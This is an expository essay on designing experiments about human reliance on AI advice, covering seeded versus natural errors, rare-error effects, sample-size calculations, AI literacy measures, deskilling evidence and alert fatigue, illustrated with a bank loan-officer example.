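Natural errors are mistakes the AI makes by itself, and seeded errors are ones that researchers insert. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) used simulated AI output because the images a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from the rest. Seeding errors also lets researchers show some people right advice and others wrong advice on the same case.

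If a researcher creates an error by changing the AI's advice from "approve" to "decline", no model has produced an explanation or confidence level for the new advice. The researcher has to invent them, and so decides how useful the tool will be. Studies of explanations and uncertainty estimates should therefore mainly use errors the model actually made.

Researchers can also alter the inputs and let the model make its own mistakes, as Matschak and colleagues did with cars. Johnson tested a model on creatures in more varied positions than those in its training data, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 69 per cent. Errors produced this way come with the model's real explanation and confidence.

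Seeded errors can change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had people search for rare letters and added trials with known targets. This helped people find the rare letters, but mostly those that appeared often in the added trials. Similarly, a loan officer who sees many seeded mistakes about income may get better at spotting only those mistakes. Seeded errors should therefore resemble the AI's real ones in kind and proportion.

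### When wrong advice is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1 per cent of all cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read just those 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, they missed 12 per cent. They knew the second reading was only a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

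*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

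A good AI also rarely gives wrong advice. Matzen and colleagues varied a simulated AI's accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent and found that people were less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high.

Johnson's participants received wrong advice on 12 of 40 cases. A study with 30 per cent wrong advice may overstate how many errors people would catch at 2 per cent. The loan officer and tool B from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose that when errors are rare, she rejects only 3 per cent of right advice instead of 10, while her sensitivity (d′) stays the same:

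| Wrong advice rejected | No tool | Tool B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test with 20% wrong advice | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| At work with 2% wrong advice | 13% | 27% | 14 points |

The test overstates both her detection rate and the tool's benefit in percentage points. Her d′ is the same in both settings, which is another reason to make it the primary outcome.

Feedback and practice also affect how people respond to rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every trial. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20 per cent of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these images when half of a separate set of images, which came with feedback, showed cancerous cells than when only 20 per cent did. Practice cases should therefore contain wrong advice about as often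 as the real task does.

If the workplace error rate would make the study too long, researchers can test two higher error rates and see whether detection falls as errors become rarer. To make the comparison fair, the groups tested at each rate should see many of the same cases. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared advice that was right 65 or 90 per cent of the time and kept 75 per cent of the trials identical.

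### Finding errors by strong models

If a model is wrong on 2 per cent of ordinary applications, researchers need about 2,500 of them to collect 50 natural errors. They could use more unusual applications instead, but a tool that works on those may not help with the ones the bank receives.

Studying the longer tasks that people now give to AI may be more useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI that does programming work in many steps. The participants were confident but missed faults that caused no obvious failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A bank could similarly test whether officers find a mistake in an AI's full credit report, rather than only whether they accept its advice to approve or decline.

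Results from older AI systems may not hold for newer ones. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the performance of people and AI together with that of the better of the two alone. The difference varied significantly with the year of publication, even though all the experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. A bank can use past cases and a pilot to check whether its AI resembles the older system in error rate, accuracy relative to people, and how well the tool separates right outputs from wrong ones. If it doesn't, researchers should again compare advice alone with advice plus the tool, using outputs from both systems on the same cases. If the tool raises d′ by a similar amount with both systems, the older findings are more likely to apply.

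### Experts, trainees and online workers

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Trainees may gain the most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI.

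Online workers are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts, and can stand in for them on some questions. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how rarity affected professionals and novices, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that participant type made no significant difference.

The results in that meta-analysis depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. If a bank's officers are right on 85 per cent of applications and its AI on 80, online workers who are right on 55 per cent would be a poor substitute. It would be better to give the online workers a task on which they, like the officers, slightly outperform the AI. An invented task like Johnson's makes this easier, because anyone can learn it from a tutorial and researchers can adjust its difficulty. But it can't show whether officers use what they know about lending, so the bank still needs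 a test with its own staff.

### Stakes and payment

People may check advice more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them, but the evidence is mixed. Johnson offered one group a bonus of £1.50 and described the creatures' illness as mild. The other group could earn £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target, and read that the illness was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer but was no more accurate, and it accepted more wrong advice.

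This is weak evidence that high stakes do harm. Only 52 people remained in the analysis, and both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so the stakes may not have felt very different. In another experiment, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 points without stakes and by 11 points with them.

Researchers should give every group the same incentives and make them resemble those at work. The bonus should therefore penalise costlier mistakes more heavily.

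### Online participants who secretly use AI

A participant who asks a chatbot about each case is getting advice that the researchers don't know about. If the chatbot is better than the AI in the study, she may seem good at catching errors. If she is in the group meant to work without AI, she can't serve as a control.

The best evidence suggests that participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, rarely use AI to complete tasks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records of 712,930 completed tasks. They found AI help in 1 per cent of these tasks, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the cases. The true rate may be higher, because many of these workers also used other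 AI services. AI help was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which may include studies of advice.

Estimates from single studies are higher. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9 per cent of 928 Prolific participants gave answers in 2025 that appeared to come from AI or another person. Its simulations suggest that this much undetected cheating could increase the sample size a study needs by up to 30 per cent.

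Amazon Mechanical Turk looks much worse than Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on both platforms and suspected AI use by 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that 33 to 56 per cent of accounts in two Mechanical Turk studies belonged to people who controlled several accounts, so these accounts cannot be counted as independent participants.

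Fully automated respondents seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of responses from 12 providers, but 16 per cent from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study, and a critic pointed out that outsiders couldn't test its detection tool.

Xu and Malkin detected AI use mainly by recording when people copied survey text and pasted in long answers. This method works less well when people only click "accept" or "reject". Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the tasks with AI help included choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector does not check. Researchers can still record when participants copy a case or leave the page, though people also leave for innocent reasons. Researchers can also ask participants to type a reason for their decision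 on a few cases, then examine the keystrokes.

Asking participants not to use AI takes little effort and may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked was suspected of using AI, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, though the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste had a drawback on Mechanical Turk, where 29 per cent of people then gave very poor answers. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is not enough, since nobody on Prolific admitted to it. Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance and apply them equally to every group.

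### How many people the study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong advice that people reject. They accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test) and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If all judgements were independent, each group would need:

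*[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356 judgements*

Here 0.35 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people reject advice more readily than others. If each person sees 10 wrong outputs and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, researchers have to multiply the 356 judgements by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs about 1,000 judgements, or 100 people.

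| Wrong outputs per person | People per group | Cases each at 20% wrong | Cases each at 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 129 | 25 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 86 | 100 | 1,000 |

Showing each participant 20 wrong outputs instead of 10 doubles their work but reduces the number of people needed by only 14 per group. At a 2 per cent error rate, each participant would have to judge 500 cases to see 10 wrong outputs, which would take almost three hours at 20 seconds per case. A study at that rate might do better to recruit 356 people per group and show each of them 50 cases, including one wrong output.

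These figures still assume that the tool helps equally on every wrong output. Suppose its benefit averages 10 points but varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone sees the same 10 wrong outputs, the choice of cases adds a standard error of 15 ÷ √10 = 4.7 points. With 100 people per group, power falls to roughly 40 per cent. Recruiting more people can't raise it back to 80 per cent, because they would all judge the same 10 cases.

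If the researchers instead draw each person's 10 wrong outputs at random from a pool of 40, this extra standard error falls to 2.4 points, and about 180 people per group would give 80 per cent power. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined used between 15 and 500 different cases, and their meta-analysis did not account for the extra uncertainty in studies with few cases.

For d′, researchers also have to allow for chance variation in how often people reject correct advice. The safest way to choose the sample size is to run the planned analysis on many simulated datasets.

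### Analysing the results

If researchers treat the 1,000 judgements in each group as independent, they will find a "significant" difference about 24 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent, when the tool has no effect. A mixed-effects model avoids this by allowing people to differ in how readily they reject advice and cases to differ in difficulty. It should also allow the tool's benefit to vary between cases. Johnson used a model with effects for both people and cases to analyse how decision time related to reliance. To measure d′, researchers can add the same effects to the probit regression described earlier.

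To claim that a tool works only for novices, researchers need to test the difference between its effects on novices and experts (the interaction). Suppose the tool helps novices by 10 points and experts by 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first gain is significant, but the 4-point difference has a standard error of 5.7 and could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects would take about 800 people in total, compared with 200 for a 10-point effect in a single population. Even a clear difference would show only that the tool helps novices more. To show that it doesn't help experts, researchers would need an equivalence test.

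Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any benefit or harm is too small to matter, after first deciding how small that is. Suppose a bank would buy a tool only if it raised the share of wrong advice that people reject by at least 5 percentage points. If the study finds a gain of 1 point with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −5 to 7, the tool might still be worth buying. If the interval runs from −2 to 4, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. If there were no variation between cases, an interval that narrow would require about 360 people per group, each judging 10 wrong outputs.

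Many null results do not settle whether one display works better than another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from wrong advice most often when they saw probabilities and least often when they saw written explanations. The differences were not significant, but this does not show that the two displays work equally well. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* shows how to choose a margin. It tested whether errors on easy tasks reduced AI use at least as much as two additional errors, using a margin of $0.05 based on pilot data and on what difference would matter in practice.

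Researchers should preregister the margin, primary outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and model. This means publishing them in a dated plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned tests from those added later.

If a useless tool is tested on ten independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 40 per cent. Xu and Malkin used the Šidák correction, which would require a p-value below about 0.005 for each of ten outcomes. Johnson compared accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance between the two stakes groups. Only over-reliance differed significantly, and its p-value was so close to 0.05 that it would not remain significant after a correction for three outcomes. A study with one primary outcome can test it at 5 per cent and correct only the others.

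## Testing whether users learn something that lasts

A loan officer who catches more wrong advice when her screen shows an uncertainty estimate may have learned nothing. If she simply double-checks every application with an estimate below 70 per cent, she will miss the same errors as before once the bank switches the estimate off. To show that she has gained AI literacy, researchers have to test whether her improvement persists when conditions change.

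Suppose she notices during training that the AI is often wrong about new clients. Five tests show how far that knowledge takes her:

| Test | What changes | What she needs in order to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Tool removal | The advice stays, but the explanation or estimate goes | To spot the risky applications from the file alone |
| New cases | She has never seen these applications | A rule, not a memory of particular applicants |
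| Another AI | The advice comes from a system with different failures | A way of finding out where an AI fails |
| Delay | Several weeks pass without practice | A habit or memory that lasts |
| Unaided work | She gets no advice at all | Knowledge of lending |

Removing the explanations or uncertainty estimates tests whether users can judge the AI's advice without them, while removing the AI tests whether users can do the task themselves. A loan officer may learn a good deal about lending from explanations and still accept wrong advice whenever it appears, or may learn exactly when to distrust the AI without getting better at assessing applicants.

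The second AI must fail on different cases from the first. If it is also bad at new clients, the officer's old rule still works and she hasn't had to transfer anything. If it is good at new clients but bad at the self-employed, the old rule leads her to reject good advice, and she may do worse than someone with no training. Researchers can run several AIs on past applications and pick two that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. Nobody can know a new system's weak spots at first, so researchers should also measure how quickly she finds them once she gets feedback.

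### Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy

A questionnaire is much easier to run than any of these tests. SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy", has 31 items on which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Performance tests use questions that have right answers. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both kinds of measure. The teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". They also answered questions such as which of four classroom tasks calls for a high temperature setting, which makes a chatbot's answers more varied.

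Self-ratings and test scores barely agree. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, collected these correlations:

| Sample | Self-rating compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 120 German-speaking adults | An AI knowledge test | 0.21 |
| 514 German-speaking adults | AICOS, a 51-question test | 0.04 |
| 2,131 German-speaking adults | A 12-question version of AICOS | 0.05 |
| 288 Taiwanese teachers | Three parts of a 25-question test | 0.07 to 0.24 |

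The first three have a combined correlation of 0.055, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If both scores follow bell curves, someone who rates herself in the top half has about a 52 per cent chance of scoring in the top half. Noise in the tests doesn't explain this, because AICOS correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test. A correlation that strong would raise the chance to about 70 per cent.

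The pooled figure combines only three correlations, all from one research programme and all based on versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, MAILS. The largest study reports a p-value that doesn't match its correlation, and none of the three used SNAIL. But *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced AICOS, describes the same weak relationship in earlier research. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a negative correlation of −0.39 among students, although its p-value of 0.21 implies a sample of only about a dozen.

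Performance tests are better, but most of them measure knowledge, which people may fail to use when they are busy. In one study that Verí describes, 83 people took GLAT, a 20-question test on generative AI, and then did tasks with a generative AI system. Their test scores predicted their performance better than their self-rated proficiency did. Verí also found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to supervise an AI agent, such as limiting its permissions and checking that it did the work it reported. A study of explanations or uncertainty estimates can therefore include a knowledge test, but its main evidence should be how well people tell right advice from wrong on new cases.

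### Better scores and inflated self-assessments

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, examined self-assessment and self-rated literacy together. The same research also appears as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, so the two titles are not separate evidence. In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT-4o while solving 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They had to send it at least one message per problem, and afterwards estimated how many problems they had solved. The second study, with 452 people, added a group without AI and a bonus payment for accurate estimates.

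| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Problems solved (of 20) | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5, so AI raised scores by a little over 3 points in both studies. Participants with AI overestimated their scores by about 4 points. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people who used it.

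The second study gives little evidence that AI caused the overestimation, since people without it were just as far off. But the comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too fast. People with AI may also have been overconfident partly because they overestimated the AI. In the first study, they thought ChatGPT alone would solve about 18 problems, about 4 more than it did.

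People who rated their technical understanding higher on SNAIL overestimated themselves more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. These correlations are weak, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in how much people overestimated themselves. The correlation with critical appraisal was weaker and significant only in the second study. Practical application had no significant correlation in either study.

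Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI literacy alone isn't enough for good self-assessment. Their studies can't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse at judging themselves, because they didn't teach participants about AI. Participants filled in SNAIL after the problems, and people who rate themselves generously will probably report both a high score and a good understanding of AI. Self-ratings have little to do with test results, so SNAIL may have measured confidence more than knowledge. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning some people to a course on AI, then measuring everyone's knowledge and calibration. Meanwhile, a bank shouldn't assume that an officer who rates her AI skills highly knows when she is wrong.

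### What people learn from explanations

The experiments by Fernandes and colleagues didn't test how people performed without AI after working with it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 online participants in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented characters. They did this alone for 5 characters, then with or without an AI for 14 more, and then alone for another 5. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

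An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation compared that choice with an alternative. For example, the AI recommended Pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old character who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers trained a model on other lay people's choices to predict which mistake people were likely to make. Another group saw the AI's choice compared with a random alternative, and a further group saw it compared with the answer they had just given.

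| Group | Right answers in the final test without AI |
|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 32% |
| Ordinary explanations | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% |

People learned more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely mistake than from ordinary explanations, with an effect size of 0.35 (interval 0.11 to 0.60). The difference was less than half a question on a five-question test. People given ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than people without AI. The advantage over the group without AI may be inflated in every row, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise from the groups with AI, but not from the group without it. No group saw advice without an explanation, so people may have learned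 partly from the advice itself.

People learned about exercise but not about the AI, and they followed 58 per cent of its wrong recommendations whichever kind of explanation they saw. The final test came minutes after the training and involved no AI, so it can't show whether their new knowledge would have helped them catch the AI's errors or would have lasted a week. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

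In an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people's own decisions did not improve after they saw recommendations with explanations, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. People may skip the reasons once they have the answer. The better results in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues may have depended on feedback, because everyone saw the right answers during practice.

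Feedback may matter for learning about the AI too. In case-by-case data from three experiments with feedback, Berger and colleagues found that people came to side with the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals. Such evidence is scarce, because only 6 of the 124 studies in a separate review they cite gave outcome feedback.

### Teaching people to question an AI

A school or employer can teach people directly to question AI advice, rather than rely on explanations to teach them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised checking answers and improving prompts. Two days later they solved six science problems, unrelated to the practice tasks, with a chatbot, as did pupils who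 had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| Result | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Sensitivity to incomplete prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
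| Final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was in follow-up questions (effect size 0.80). The completeness of the prompt also had more influence on whether trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers correct. The gain in final scores was about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly, so the workshop may have made pupils more willing to question any prompt without making them much better at recognising bad ones. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and habits of thought were unrelated to their scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04).

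The school assigned whole classes by timetable, but the analysis treats pupils as independent of their classes, so one good science class could account for some of the difference. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study does show some transfer from the workshop's tasks to science problems. It doesn't test transfer to an AI that fails in different ways, and every pupil had a chatbot during the test.

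Puppart and Aru (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose which secondary school students would read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52 per cent of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce that share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

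Reading a text takes less time than a workshop and involves no practice, which may explain why the results differ. The studies also measured different things, and neither tested anyone weeks later.

### Losing skill and failing to gain it

Using AI may also erode the skill people need to check it, as Buijsman and colleagues fear. A single test at the end of a study can't distinguish this loss from a missed chance to learn. Suppose officers are right on 62 per cent of applications, and half of them then work with AI for a year. If the AI users stay at 62 per cent while the others improve to 68 through practice, the AI users have missed a chance to learn. If the AI users fall to 56 while the others stay at 62, the AI users have lost skill. The test would show a gap of 6 points in both cases.

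In the best-known experiment, AI help probably kept students from learning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises this field experiment, which Bastani and colleagues ran with 994 students. Practising maths with a GPT-4 chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent during practice, but in later tests without AI, those students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm. These students were still acquiring the skill, so we can infer little from the result about an officer with twenty years of experience.

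There is less evidence on experienced workers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had spent years using a system for managing fixed assets. Their loss of skill became apparent only when their firm stopped using the system. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes self-monitoring, but it relies partly on other reviews, and people who monitor themselves poorly may be the ones who use AI most.

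The most widely discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

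Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers had no comparison centres that went without AI. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the workload, the staff on duty or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, and nobody knows how many the doctors missed. Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Doctors may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help, and they might recover quickly if AI were permanently removed.

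A stronger study would introduce AI at some centres before others, chosen at random, and measure unaided detection at all of them over the same months. It could also have doctors review recorded procedures with known polyps, so that differences between patients wouldn't affect the measure of their skill. Testing the doctors again after several weeks without AI would show whether any loss of skill was temporary.

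People's confidence may not fall when their skill does. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's even after they went back to working alone. An officer whose unaided judgement has got worse may therefore not notice the decline, which is a reason to ask for confidence ratings in every unaided test.

### One study in seven phases

A single experiment can test for lasting skill and for its loss. It needs two AIs, A and B, that are equally accurate but fail on different applications, and three randomly assigned groups:

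| Phase | Tool group | Advice group | No-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretest | Unaided, then advice from A | Same | Same |
| 2. Training, with right answers shown | Advice from A with the tool | Advice from A | No AI |
| 3. Test with the tool | Advice from A with the tool | Advice from A | No AI |
| 4. Test without the tool | Advice from A | Same | Same |
| 5. Test on another AI | Advice from B | Same | Same |
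| 6. Unaided test | No AI | Same | Same |
| 7. Six weeks later | Phases 4 to 6 again | Same | Same |

All groups see the same new applications in each phase, and no one learns the right answers outside the training. Half of each group should train on A and transfer to B, and the other half should do the reverse, in case one AI's errors are easier to spot. To find out whether a course makes the tool more useful, the bank can give the course to half of each group.

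Researchers should compare the groups within each phase. Everyone gets more practice and more tired as the study goes on, so a change from one phase to the next could have nothing to do with the tool. The comparison between the tool group and the advice group then separates three outcomes. The invented numbers are the tool group's advantage in d′:

| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Another AI | Six weeks later |
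|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill limited to one system | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 on the first AI, 0 on the other |
| General competence | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 on the first AI, +0.2 on the other |

Dependence on the tool may be acceptable to the bank if it can guarantee that the tool will always be available, just as dependence on a calculator is. But the bank should worry if the tool group does worse than the advice group once the tool is removed, because that would suggest the officers had stopped doing checks they would otherwise have learned.

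To report dependence, researchers need an equivalence test showing that the advantage without the tool is too small to matter.

An advantage with another AI may also come from knowing more about lending rather than from AI literacy, because officers who know more about lending will catch more errors by any AI. Researchers can check this by running both AIs on the applications from the unaided test without showing anyone the advice. They can then calculate d′ from the unaided answers, as for any group that works without AI. If the tool group's advantage is as large there as it is with the advice on screen, the officers have become better lenders, and the study has not shown that they are better at judging AI. That may be just as useful to the bank, but it wouldn't help an officer who moved to a different kind of work.

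The no-AI group shows how unaided skill changes without AI advice. If this group improves between the pretest and the unaided test while the advice group stays the same, working with AI has reduced how much the advice group learned. If the advice group falls below its own pretest score and the no-AI group does not, the advice group has lost skill. An hour or two of training is unlikely to undo years of experience, so only a much longer study at work could rule out such a loss.

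By the earlier calculation, a test with 10 wrong outputs per person requires about 100 people per group, before allowing for differences between cases. If a quarter of recruits don't return after six weeks, researchers need to recruit about 134 per group, or 402 in all. They should also check whether one group loses more people than the others. If officers who found the tool confusing don't return, the delayed test will make the tool group look better than it is.

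During the six weeks, officers may keep using the bank's own AI system or ask a chatbot about an application, so researchers should record what they use and how often. At the end of the study, everyone can work through one more set of applications with advice from a third AI, this time with the right answer shown after each case. Officers with general competence should then learn faster, because they know how to look for an AI's weak spots and should need fewer mistakes to find them.

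## Running field studies

If five loan officers at a bank branch share 1,000 applications a month and the AI is wrong on 2 per cent of them, each officer sees about one wrong output a week. In a typical experiment, she would see one every few minutes. Buijsman and colleagues worry that people who have little to do except wait for a doubtful case will stop responding to uncertainty warnings. An hour in a laboratory can't test this, so researchers need to study the tool in the workplace over months.

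### Fading attention and ignored alerts

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx explain that people who rely too much on automation may follow a wrong prompt (a commission error) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an omission error). In a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, 75 per cent of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25 per cent with a traditional checklist. An uncertainty display could also cause omission errors if officers assume that an application without a warning needs no checking.

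Hospitals have the most experience with workplace warnings. People respond less to alerts when they receive so many, a problem called alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 per cent fewer alerts.

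An override doesn't prove that someone ignored the alert, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. The clinician may have had a good reason. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first.

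People do not always respond less to warnings over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked a warning about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 60 per cent of the warnings in 2020, 66 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2024. The warning was specific and appeared only 2,361 times in five years, which may be why clinicians kept responding to it.

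It would be hard to make an uncertainty warning at the bank that specific. Suppose it flags the 300 most uncertain of the branch's 1,000 applications, including 14 of the 20 with wrong outputs. The flag is informative, since it marks 70 per cent of wrong outputs and only 29 per cent of right ones. But errors are so rare that 286 of the 300 warnings are false alarms, and an officer sees about 21 warnings for every wrong output flagged.

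### Using the estimate as a filter

Buijsman and colleagues propose a filter that would let the AI decide the 700 less uncertain applications alone and leave the other 300 to officers. Of the outputs officers would judge, 4.7 per cent are wrong, compared with 2 per cent across all 1,000 applications. Nobody would check the 700 outputs that the AI decides alone, six of which are wrong.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Dutch researchers tested such a filter on 41,469 past mammograms. They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI was certain enough to decide 38 per cent of the examinations alone, and two radiologists read the rest. The filter would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under standard reading by two radiologists.

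But the researchers combined the AI's decisions with readings that radiologists had made years earlier, during ordinary screening. No radiologist worked with the filter, so the study can't show whether people pay more attention when they have fewer images to read. A filter can also select examinations where the AI makes more errors without selecting those with more cancers. In this study, there were 8.6 cancers per 1,000 among the uncertain examinations and 9.8 among the certain ones, so cancers would have been no more common in the images radiologists had left to read.

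In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

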